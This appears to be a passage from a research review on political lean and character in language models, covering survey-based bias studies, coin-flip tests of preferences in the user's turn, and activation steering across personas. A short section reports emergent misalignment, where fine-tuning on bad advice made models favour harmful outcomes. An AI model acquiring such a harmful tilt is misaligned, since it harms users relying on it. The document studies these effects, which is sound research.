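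Of the 41 models with enough answers to score, 29 scored zero or higher and 12 scored below zero, slightly on the Republican side. Ten models scored above +0.4, but none scored below −0.4. Models that leaned Republican on polarised subjects often gave answers that showed less concern about global issues, though some showed strong concern about discrimination. The association between the two classifications was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the test used 34 models spread over 12 combinations, too few for a reliable result.

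The lean of post-trained models thus seems fairly uniform across economics and culture, but not across every topic. Religion was an exception for two of OpenAI's older models in OpinionQA, and Aldahoul and colleagues found models that were liberal on healthcare and conservative on guns or policing.

### Other countries and other languages

Whether a model leans left or right of human opinion, and by how much, can also depend on which humans it is compared with. Suppose 55% of Americans and 85% of people in another country think that the government should pay for everyone's healthcare, and a model gives that answer a probability of 75%. The model is 20 points to the left of Americans and 10 points to the right of people in the other country.

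Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew and World Values Survey questions to compare models' answers with those of people in different countries. Moore and colleagues summarise its main result as a bias towards American opinion in Claude. We can infer little from this about whether Claude leans left or right, since a model can resemble Americans more than it resembles Germans or Japanese and still be well to the left of most Americans.

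Results on the effect of language appear to conflict. Moore and colleagues translated questions between English, Chinese, German and Japanese and found large models relatively consistent. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites Yuksel and colleagues, who found that the language of the query significantly shifted models' political orientation.

Both could be right, because a measure of consistency on single questions can miss a small shift that all the questions share, and a common lean is that kind of shift. If a translation lowered support for the liberal answer from 60% to 50% on every question, the divergence on each question would be only 0.007, but the model's overall position would move by ten percentage points.

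### Why random answers look centrist

Rozado's 2024 study also included five base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored very close to the political centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated test-taker answering at random.

Random answers produce a central score because orientation tests include statements that favour each side. Suppose a test has 62 statements and counts each left-wing answer as −1 and each right-wing answer as +1. A random responder averages zero, and a typical result is 1/√62, or about 0.13, away from it. Averaging ten repetitions shrinks that distance to about 0.04, so the responder looks like a steady centrist.

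On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the post-trained models. Rozado retried each failed question up to ten times. A separate language model matched the valid responses to the options on the test. Rozado checked a sample by hand and agreed with its matches for 93% of the post-trained models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive and says they can't establish whether the lean of post-trained models began in pretraining or afterwards.

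The base models' central scores still count against a strong hidden lean, unless nearly all the recorded answers were random, but they can't exclude a weak one. If a base model had the same economic lean as the average post-trained model, −3.69, and only 40% of its recorded answers reflected that lean, it would score about −1.5, which ought to be visible after ten repetitions.

Rozado attributes the base models' central scores to opposing views that cancelled out, not to moderate views. However, random answers also produce a mixture of left-wing and right-wing responses, and a total score can't distinguish random answers from opposing views.

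### The objection to forced choices

Most people don't ask a chatbot to pick from a list of answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an online critique of one much-publicised study, reports how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responded when simply asked for their opinions on 62 political statements. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered five directly. GPT-3.5 declined on 33 and answered 24 directly. When the prompt required a choice from a list, both models answered directly about 80% of the time.

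The criticized study asked the model for its own views and those of the average Democrat and the average Republican in a single prompt. According to Colin Fraser, a critic the article cites, putting the Republican first made the model agree with Republicans most of the time. If a lean reverses when two requests are reordered, it would be hard to attribute to any character.

Repeated attempts can also hide refusals. A model that declined a question 84% of the time would still have about an 83% chance of answering at least once in ten attempts. GPT-4 declined much less often in Rozado's tests, where the prompts pushed it to choose an option, but any test that keeps only valid answers can hide refusals. In Peng and colleagues' study, closed models gave valid responses only 45% of the time, compared with 76% for open models, even though the researchers followed up failed prompts by telling the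 model to ignore its usual norms.

Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to such tests changed with the wording and format, and compared the results to a spinning arrow. Rozado replied that the arrow keeps pointing in a similar direction across repetitions, models and tests. Scores typically varied by about 7% between repetitions for post-trained models and 18% for base models.

This is a good reply if the question is whether a model has an overall lean, but it doesn't show that the model has settled opinions. A model could pick the left-wing answer to each of 62 statements with a probability of 70%, independently each time. Its share of left-wing answers would usually be within about six percentage points of 70%, but it would change its answer to 42% of the statements from one run to the next. Also, one of Rozado's eleven tests, the Nolan Test, classified most of the post-trained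 models as centrist, and he doesn't know why its results differed from the others.

A reader of the critique raised a different objection, that a model which declines to state opinions may still slant its discussion of the same topics. Testing this requires examining the text the model writes when it isn't asked for an opinion.

### What the models write when they are free to choose

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 20 post-trained and six base models in four ways. One was another set of orientation tests, on which the base models again scored near the centre. The other three used longer texts:

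- He counted phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants".
- GPT-4o-mini judged whether the models' policy recommendations were left-wing, centrist or right-wing.
- GPT-4o-mini also rated how favourably the models wrote about 290 public figures.

The post-trained models leaned left on all three of these measures, and the base models did too, but more mildly. The results suggest that the orientation tests had missed a slight left lean in the base models, and Rozado thinks this may be because the base models answered those tests incoherently.

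Rozado ran similar tests with European subjects in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*. The table gives the average sentiment on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Subject | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| Right-wing parties | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Mainstream left-wing ideologies | +0.21 | +0.79 |
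| Mainstream right-wing ideologies | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Far left | −0.18 | +0.06 |
| Far right | −0.46 | −0.77 |

The gap between left and right is larger in the post-trained models in every comparison. For parties, it grows from 0.13 to 0.56. The base and post-trained averages have a correlation of 0.98, or 0.95 without the far right, the most extreme row. The post-trained average is roughly 0.37 plus 2.4 times the base average, as if post-training had made the models more positive in general and widened differences that already existed.

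This seems to fit the inheritance view better than the idea of a new set of preferences. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the figures are six averages over groups of models, not results for matched pairs. GPT-4o-mini also rated all the texts, so any tendency it has to read writing about the far right as negative would appear in both columns.

The lean is not uniform in these tests either. The post-trained models wrote only slightly more favourably about left-wing national leaders (0.48) than about right-wing ones (0.36), and the direction varied between countries.

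Some of the slight lean in base models may come from the tasks. Rozado notes that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make any model's text look more Democratic. A reader suggested that requests for policy recommendations resemble reports by charities and academics, who tend to write from the left. A base model would then write in the style of those reports without leaning left on other tasks. This explanation fits the results for parties and ideologies less well, because those prompts were the same for both sides.

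### How far developers' models agree

All 20 post-trained models in Rozado's 2025 study, which came from eight organisations, leaned left on his combined measure. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites a 2025 test by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, in which every leading model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements. Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral. On personality tests, more advanced models usually score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*.

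The 12 slightly Republican models in Peng and colleagues' study are exceptions to the lean, and they include two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the highest Democratic scores in the same study. Google also made both the least and the most left-leaning models in Rozado's ranking. A company's politics or its general instructions to staff can't easily explain such a wide range. Peng and colleagues found no significant link between a model's lean and the region where its developer is based, although 41 models are too few to rule one out.

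These studies compare overall scores, which can agree even if the models give different answers. Suppose two models each choose the liberal option on 70% of questions, independently of each other. They lean equally far left, but they give the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), slightly more than the 50% expected if both chose at random. To show that models share a character, a study would have to compare their deviations from human opinion question by question, in both base and post-trained models.

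The 20 models in the 2025 study are also not all independent. Meta made five of them, and Nous Research built one by training Mistral's Mixtral further, so some of the agreement is between closely related models.

### Why they might agree

Shared pretraining text is the most directly supported explanation, because base models from different families lean slightly left in their longer texts. Rozado lists Wikipedia, news articles and academic papers as possible sources of the slant, but notes that they are only a small part of the training text. The explanation also has to cover how much larger the lean is after post-training. Noise in the base models' writing could hide part of their lean, but it doesn't explain why post-trained models write more negatively about the far right and more positively about everything else in the table.

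The people who write and rate training examples could be causing the increase. They may share cultural norms, or, as Rozado suggests, judge responses by what they think their employers want. Different companies might then produce similar models without intending to. If this explanation is right, the lean should change when a developer hires different people or gives them different instructions, but outsiders usually can't check this.

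Developers also train their models on the output of other chatbots. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's preferences could have spread this way, but he doubts that every developer used enough of its output to determine its model's politics. Copying ChatGPT also can't explain where the lean began, because OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, both released before ChatGPT, were already closer to Democrats than to Republicans. If copying is important, a model trained on a chatbot's output should share the chatbot's odd answers to particular questions, not just its position on a left–right scale.

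A shared idea of what an assistant is would lead models to give similar answers even if their developers shared no data or staff. Rozado similarly suggests that models might extend cultural expectations that aren't explicitly political into political subjects. A model that learns to be considerate and careful might adopt the politics that usually go with those traits in its training text. This is essentially the persona view, and it fits the agreement on openness and agreeableness. But raters who reward considerate answers could also reward left-wing ones directly, which would produce the same questionnaire results.

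An experiment could separate these possibilities by training several assistants from one base model on examples with no political content. Each would have a different character, such as warm, blunt or formal, and none would learn from another chatbot's output. If the warm assistant moved left and the blunt one didn't, that would show character affects political lean even without political judgements by raters. If they all moved left by the same amount, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as the pretraining text or post-training itself.

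## Whether the same preferences appear outside the assistant's answers

A post-trained model that gives liberal answers to a questionnaire may have learned only how to fill in questionnaires. If its liberal lean belongs to a character it plays, the lean should be connected to the character's other choices, such as which tasks it would rather do. The model should also show the character's preferences when it writes that character's lines, but not when it writes someone else's. A preference that appears in everyone's lines probably comes from something broader than a role.

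Chats are useful for checking this because a language model can predict both the user's words and the assistant's. In post-training, developers normally score the model only on the assistant's words, with the user's words as context, so the training gives no direct signal about what users are likely to say. If post-training taught a model only how to play the Assistant, the model should still predict a user's next word much as its base model does.

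### A coin that chooses the task

Marks and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message:

1. The message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user wants done. In one example, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice. Tails means writing a program that works out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible.
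2. The user reports flipping the coin, and the message breaks off just before the result.
3. The researchers read the probabilities that the model gives to "heads" and "tails" as the user's next word.

In this example, Claude gave heads 88% and tails 1%. The rest went to other continuations.

The researchers repeated the test with five tasks that Claude was known to prefer and five that it was known to avoid. A model might favor the word "heads" regardless of the task, so they wrote two versions of each pairing, one with the preferred task on heads and one with it on tails, for a total of 50 prompts. They rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1. Claude assigned substantially more than half of the probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically stayed around 50%.

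A coin flip has a known right answer, unlike an opinion question. In the census study, base models' near-even answers suggested that they weren't handling the questions, but an even answer is correct for a coin. Researchers also don't need a human reference distribution, because any departure from 50% that depends on the tasks is a bias. The test can still miss a preference, since a base model could represent one task as better and still predict a fair coin.

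### The same test on open models

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the experiment on 13 matched pairs of models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Matching each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones gave 100 pairings. Each had four versions, which varied which task came first and which was assigned to heads, for 400 prompts in total.

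Averaging over these versions cancels out irrelevant biases, such as those toward the word "heads" or the task described first, much as averaging over answer orders did in the census study.

Nguyen's measure of bias is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so 0 means a fair coin and 1 means the coin always lands on the harmless task. The table gives the bias for six post-trained models and the corresponding probability of the harmless outcome. The last two columns show how closely the bias followed the models' stated preferences, as explained below.

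| Post-trained model | Bias | Harmless outcome | Correlation by harmful task | Correlation by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The base models in these families had biases near zero, with Qwen 2.5 72B a mild exception. They seem to have understood the prompt, since "heads" and "tails" together usually received about 90% of the probability, and never less than 56%, across all models and formats. The largest post-trained model favoured the harmless task by almost the same margin as Claude.

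Nguyen reports that the bias grows with model size in each family, although in the table the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has a larger bias than the 32-billion one. The clear exception is the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, which slightly favoured the harmful task. This reversal appears again when the test is repeated, and Nguyen has no explanation for it.

The bias doesn't depend on the chat format. Nguyen gave the post-trained models each prompt both as plain text and as an unfinished user message with the usual chat markers, and neither format consistently produced the larger bias. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the bare request for a poem, leaving out the chat markers seemed to remove the Assistant. That doesn't happen here, perhaps because the coin prompt still reads like a request to an assistant.

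### When the bias appears in training

The OLMo models again allow a test of each stage of training. In plain text, the base model for OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct had a bias of about +0.10. The bias changed little after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to about +0.40 after DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left it unchanged in plain text but increased it further in the chat format.

OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, went through the same sequence of stages and stayed near the base model's value throughout. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data. The Instruct data rank chat responses, so they reward good conduct by an assistant. The Think data pair a strong reasoner's output on reasoning problems with a weak one's. On this explanation, the bias comes from applying DPO to examples of how an assistant should behave, rather than from DPO itself.

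This is plausible, but it rests on one comparison between two pipelines that may differ in other ways. A better test would be to train the Instruct model on the Think preference data and the Think model on the Instruct preference data. It would also help to know whether the Think model prefers harmless tasks when it speaks as the assistant, which Nguyen didn't measure. If it does, a model's assistant can have strong preferences that appear only in what the assistant says.

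Nguyen cites two other studies in which 32-billion-parameter OLMo models gained or extended an ability at DPO. Macar and colleagues found that the models could not report on concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations until after DPO. G. and Lindsey found that supervised fine-tuning taught a model to recognise its own writing only in the assistant's turn, and that DPO extended this to text outside that turn. Traits of the assistant may therefore spread beyond its turn during DPO, though all three studies tested models from the same family.

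The base model's internal activity complicates this account. Nguyen used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to earlier layers, to see what each layer would have predicted. In the base model, the bias reached +0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the network, and the last layers mostly cancelled it. Supervised fine-tuning largely erased this internal bias. DPO then produced a stronger one, about +0.60, and much of it remained in the output.

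This gives the inheritance view some support, since the base model in some sense already represented the harmless task as the more likely outcome. But supervised fine-tuning erased that bias first, which shouldn't have happened if post-training had merely uncovered it. The logit lens can also give misleading results for earlier layers, because its output step is designed for the last one.

Most of the coin-flip bias appeared only at the DPO stage. In the same model family, however, the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions on all eight policy issues. The two preferences may have different origins, or averaging over many wordings may have allowed the political study to detect a weak lean that a coin flip would miss.

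### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Nguyen also tested whether emergent misalignment changes the coin-flip bias, using published versions of Llama and Qwen that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. The training changed only what the assistant said. In the examples, users made ordinary requests, and no one flipped a coin.

The fine-tuning reduced the bias in every model where it had been appreciable. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the bias fell from +0.62 to +0.11 after training on either sports or finance. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to −0.14 after sports and −0.17 after finance, so the model predicted that the coin would select the harmful task. After medical training, Llama's bias was near zero. The bias changed least in Qwen 2.5 32B.

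Llama's bias changed sign because it started close to zero, and the reversal makes the shift look larger than it was. If the bias started at the +0.078 in the table, it moved by about 0.25, roughly half as far as Qwen 14B's.

In both sets of results, the bias followed the assistant's conduct and not the users'. This helps rule out the explanation that post-training data simply teach the model what users ask for. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should give such requests more probability and lean towards the harmful outcome. Post-trained models mostly lean the other way. The fine-tuning examples contained only ordinary requests, so learning about users from them shouldn't have made harmful outcomes more likely, but the fine-tuned models gave those outcomes more probability.

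The persona view predicts that preferences can shift together after training on something else, and this is a modest example. But a single adjustable tendency to avoid harm would respond in the same way. In Qwen 14B, fine-tuning removed about half of the bias even when it was restricted to a very simple kind of weight change.

### Comparing the bias with stated preferences

If the assistant's preferences cause the coin's bias, that bias should be largest for the tasks the assistant dislikes most. To test this, Nguyen showed six post-trained models each of the 100 pairs of tasks and asked which task they would prefer to do. This time the answer came from the assistant, at the start of its turn.

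The harmless task won all 1,200 comparisons, so the choices alone couldn't distinguish one pair from another. Nguyen therefore used the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the harmless answer's probability to the harmful answer's. This measure can show differences in strength even among strong preferences. The log-odds are about 4.6 when the model gives the harmless answer a probability of 99%, and about 6.9 at 99.9%.

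Nguyen then averaged the results for each harmful task over its ten harmless partners and pooled the six models. The correlation between stated preference and coin-flip bias was 0.62 for these averages and 0.46 across individual pairs. Both correlations were positive in all six models. Squaring the pooled correlations shows that stated preference accounts for about 38% of the variation in coin-flip bias between harmful tasks and about 21% between pairs.

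The apparent danger of a task could explain the correlation. The harmful tasks range from using a stolen credit card to making nerve agents, and the most blatant ones might produce both the firmest stated preference and the largest tilt. A model that only detected how dangerous a request looked could therefore show the same correlation. A comparison that held danger constant would be more informative, such as one between harmless tasks that the assistant likes to different degrees.

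The assistant always chose the harmless task when asked directly, but the models in the table gave it only 54% to 83% of the probability on the coin flip. This seems to fit the prediction that a character's preferences are weaker outside its own role. However, the two questions aren't equivalent, because only the coin flip has a correct probability.

### A leaking character or a changed predictor

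Nguyen leaves two interpretations open. In one, the network is still a neutral predictor that plays characters, but the Assistant's traits have leaked into its predictions of other speakers. In the other, post-training has given the predictor itself preferences, so the character can no longer be separated from the network that plays it. Nguyen mentions that janus has described Claude 3 Opus in similar terms.

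Marks and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model has learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. In that case, the coin would land on the dice problem because the Assistant would prefer that outcome, and the user wouldn't need to share any of the Assistant's traits.

The training stage and the fine-tuning results are consistent with both accounts, since new training could affect either a leaked trait or a changed predictor. Nguyen proposes testing models trained to have other distinct characters, to see whether the bias changes to match the new character. Prompting might distinguish the accounts better, because it can change the character without changing the weights. If an earlier instruction to play a villain reversed the coin-flip bias, the bias would depend on the active character. If the bias stayed the same, it would more likely be a property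 of the network.

A second test, which Nguyen hasn't tried, would leave out the assistant and have the coin decide what two strangers do. If the bias disappeared, it would be tied to conversations with an assistant, but if it persisted, that would suggest a broader change in what the model expects to happen.

Other evidence suggests that post-training changes how models represent users in general. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to play the user in a conversation. Those built from base models generally did better than those built from instruction-tuned models, especially at writing like real people and ending conversations at the right point. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a small difference in the same direction for one matched pair of models. On a writing task, the behaviour of users simulated by Qwen3.5-4B-Base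 differed from real users' behaviour by 0.557, compared with 0.609 for the post-trained model. Neither result shows a preference, and narrowing could explain both, but they make it less surprising that training on the assistant's words affects predictions of the user's.

### One trait or a whole character

Even if all the coin-flip results are correct, they may not reveal a character. Every pairing in both studies set a harmless task against a harmful one. A model that had learned to avoid text about poisons and terrorist attacks would pass the test, because an outcome that leads to the harmful task makes such text more likely to follow. The same habit could explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to the anthrax instructions. Avoiding harm is a single trait, and developers deliberately train for it.

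A character should have other preferences as well, and there is some evidence that assistants do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models avoided tedium, choosing shorter tasks for work like alphabetising than for creative work. They preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when they can write freely, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

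These choices were the models' own, so they don't show that such preferences reach the user's turn. But they could supply the missing test, in which a user says that heads means alphabetising 500 names and tails means writing a short story, neither of which is harmful. If tails came up more than half the time in models that prefer stories, harm avoidance alone wouldn't explain the result. If it came up half the time, the existing results would probably reflect one heavily trained trait.

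### One preference direction in several personas

The coin-flip studies test whether the Assistant's preferences affect other speakers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether two post-trained models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, use the same internal mechanisms for different characters' preferences.

They had the models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including real chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated each model's preference score for each task, then searched for a direction in each model's activations that predicted its scores. On tasks they hadn't used in the search, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

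The direction also controlled Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it on the other's. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

They then told Gemma to play six personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist called Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The direction came only from the Assistant's choices, but steering with it worked on all six personas. On average, it moved the share of choices that went to the steered task from about 5% to about 95%.

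The sadist is the most informative case because his preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). If the direction represented only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similarly weak negative correlation with the sadist's choices, but the correlation was +0.24. In a separate test, the direction scored harmless replies higher than harmful ones under the Assistant, and lower under the sadist.

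A correlation of 0.24 is weak, so the direction captures only part of what the sadist prefers. Still, it seems to track something like what the current character would choose, rather than a fixed list of things the Assistant enjoys. If so, a persona is partly a setting that determines which options a shared preference mechanism rates highly.

Several results limit how far this picture extends:

- **A larger model.** Steering hardly worked in Qwen, although the direction predicted its choices better than in Gemma. The share of choices going to the steered task changed by at most 6 percentage points in the main test, compared with 94 for Gemma.
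- **Characters created by training.** A direction from the default Qwen Assistant did not predict the choices of a version that the researchers had fine-tuned into a sadist (a correlation of −0.10). A similar direction did transfer to fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B.
- **Other routes to a choice.** When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. The direction can control choices, but the model doesn't need it to make them.

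Gilg and colleagues didn't test base models, so the shared direction could come from pretraining, where a model has to represent what many different people want. In that case, post-training could use the existing preference mechanism and would only need to make the Assistant the character whose preferences that mechanism normally represents. Testing a base model with the same six personas would be a straightforward way to find out.

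### The Assistant as a reference point

According to the persona view, post-training makes one character the default, but the view does not cover whether this changes how the model plays the others. The LessWrong post *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* quotes Long, Sebo and colleagues, who ask whether the Assistant is an "especially privileged character". G. (2026) gives one experimental answer in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, based on how characters recognise their own writing.

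G. had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, from a librarian to a pirate. The model then read the summaries, either as one of these characters or as the Assistant, and judged whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it labelled 89% of the librarian's summaries as its own but only 5% of the pirate's. It labelled 97% of the dragon's summaries as its own when playing the pirate, but only 30% of the pirate's when playing the dragon.

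G. tried to explain these lopsided judgements by measuring the model's entropy, or how uncertain it was about each next word, as it read a summary. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the difference between the Assistant's average entropy and the character's own predicted the judgements much better than a comparison with the character who wrote the summary. The pirate tends to claim text that the model predicts more easily as the pirate than as the Assistant. Suppose the model's average entropy on one of the dragon's summaries is 2.0 as the pirate, 3.0 as the Assistant and 1.5 as the dragon. The pirate would tend to claim this summary because its entropy is 1.0 lower than the Assistant's, even though the dragon's is lower still.

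G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the other characters. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, and no other character did as well overall. It was a poor reference point for characters that resemble it, such as the professor. G. also tried the base model as the reference point for these characters, and it was middling at best.

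G. suggests that a persona prompt moves the model away from the Assistant's usual internal state. The model could then compare the current character with the Assistant, but would have no similar access to anyone else who might have written the text. G. labels this explanation speculative. The evidence consists of correlations in one model, and the main comparison concerns authorship, not preferences.

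If the explanation is right, other characters in a post-trained model are partly variations on the Assistant. When a survey asks a model to answer as a conservative or a pensioner, that character might then keep some of the Assistant's opinions wherever the prompt doesn't override them, but G. didn't test opinions.

Gilg and colleagues looked for something similar in preferences and didn't find it. They used a direction from one character to predict another's preferences, then checked whether the predictions were skewed towards the Assistant's. The skew towards the Assistant was second only to the skew towards the mathematician, but it was close to that for several other characters, so the Assistant didn't stand out. The Assistant may therefore be a reference point for recognising text without being the source of every character's preferences. The studies used different models, though, so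 they don't directly contradict each other.

### From tasks to survey opinions

None of these experiments shows that a model's task preferences are connected to the common lean that surveys try to measure. The two are measured separately, with coin-flip studies testing which tasks a model would avoid and opinion surveys covering issues such as gun laws and taxes.

Gilg and colleagues come closest to testing this. They rewrote OpinionQA questions as first-person statements and kept those that several language models all assigned to the same political side. They placed the statements in the assistant's reply and scored them along the preference direction, which they had found using only task choices. When they told Qwen to be a Democrat or a Republican, the side that scored higher changed with the party. Gemma's scores separated the two sides clearly when it was told to be a Democrat, but hardly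 at all when it was told to be a Republican.

So a direction learned from choices between tasks can also respond to political opinions, at least when the prompt supplies a political viewpoint, which partially links the two kinds of preference. This isn't evidence that the default Assistant has a political lean, because a text-embedding model trained to predict the same task scores separated the two sides about as well as the direction did under the default Assistant. The test also included no base models and didn't compare the scores with the public's answers.

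Surveys alone may not supply the missing comparison. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier work that found surveys couldn't assess base models' political bias because the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the questions. A coin flip might avoid some of this problem, since the base models in Nguyen's study mostly gave the correct even odds.

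In a political version, a user could say that a coin will decide whether they request a speech for or against stricter gun laws. With enough topics, researchers could check whether a post-trained model biases the coin towards the side it favours in an ordinary survey, while its base model doesn't. They should measure the survey answers as deviations from human opinion on each question. Otherwise, they could mistake a bias towards the more popular side for a preference of the model's own.

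*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) uses pairs of policy proposals that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had chosen between. Reversing the order of the proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices made by three families of open models, so a coin-flip version using these pairs would need Nguyen's four versions of each pair.

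The political version would also have to rule out harm avoidance. A model might treat a speech against immigration as more likely to be hateful than one in favour, and bias the coin flip for that reason alone. Safety training would then produce a political lean without any political opinions behind it. Using topics such as tax rates or farm subsidies, where neither side sounds dangerous, would make this less likely. If the survey lean and the political coin-flip bias in the OLMo checkpoints both rose at DPO in the Instruct model and stayed flat in the Think model, they would be more likely to have a common cause.
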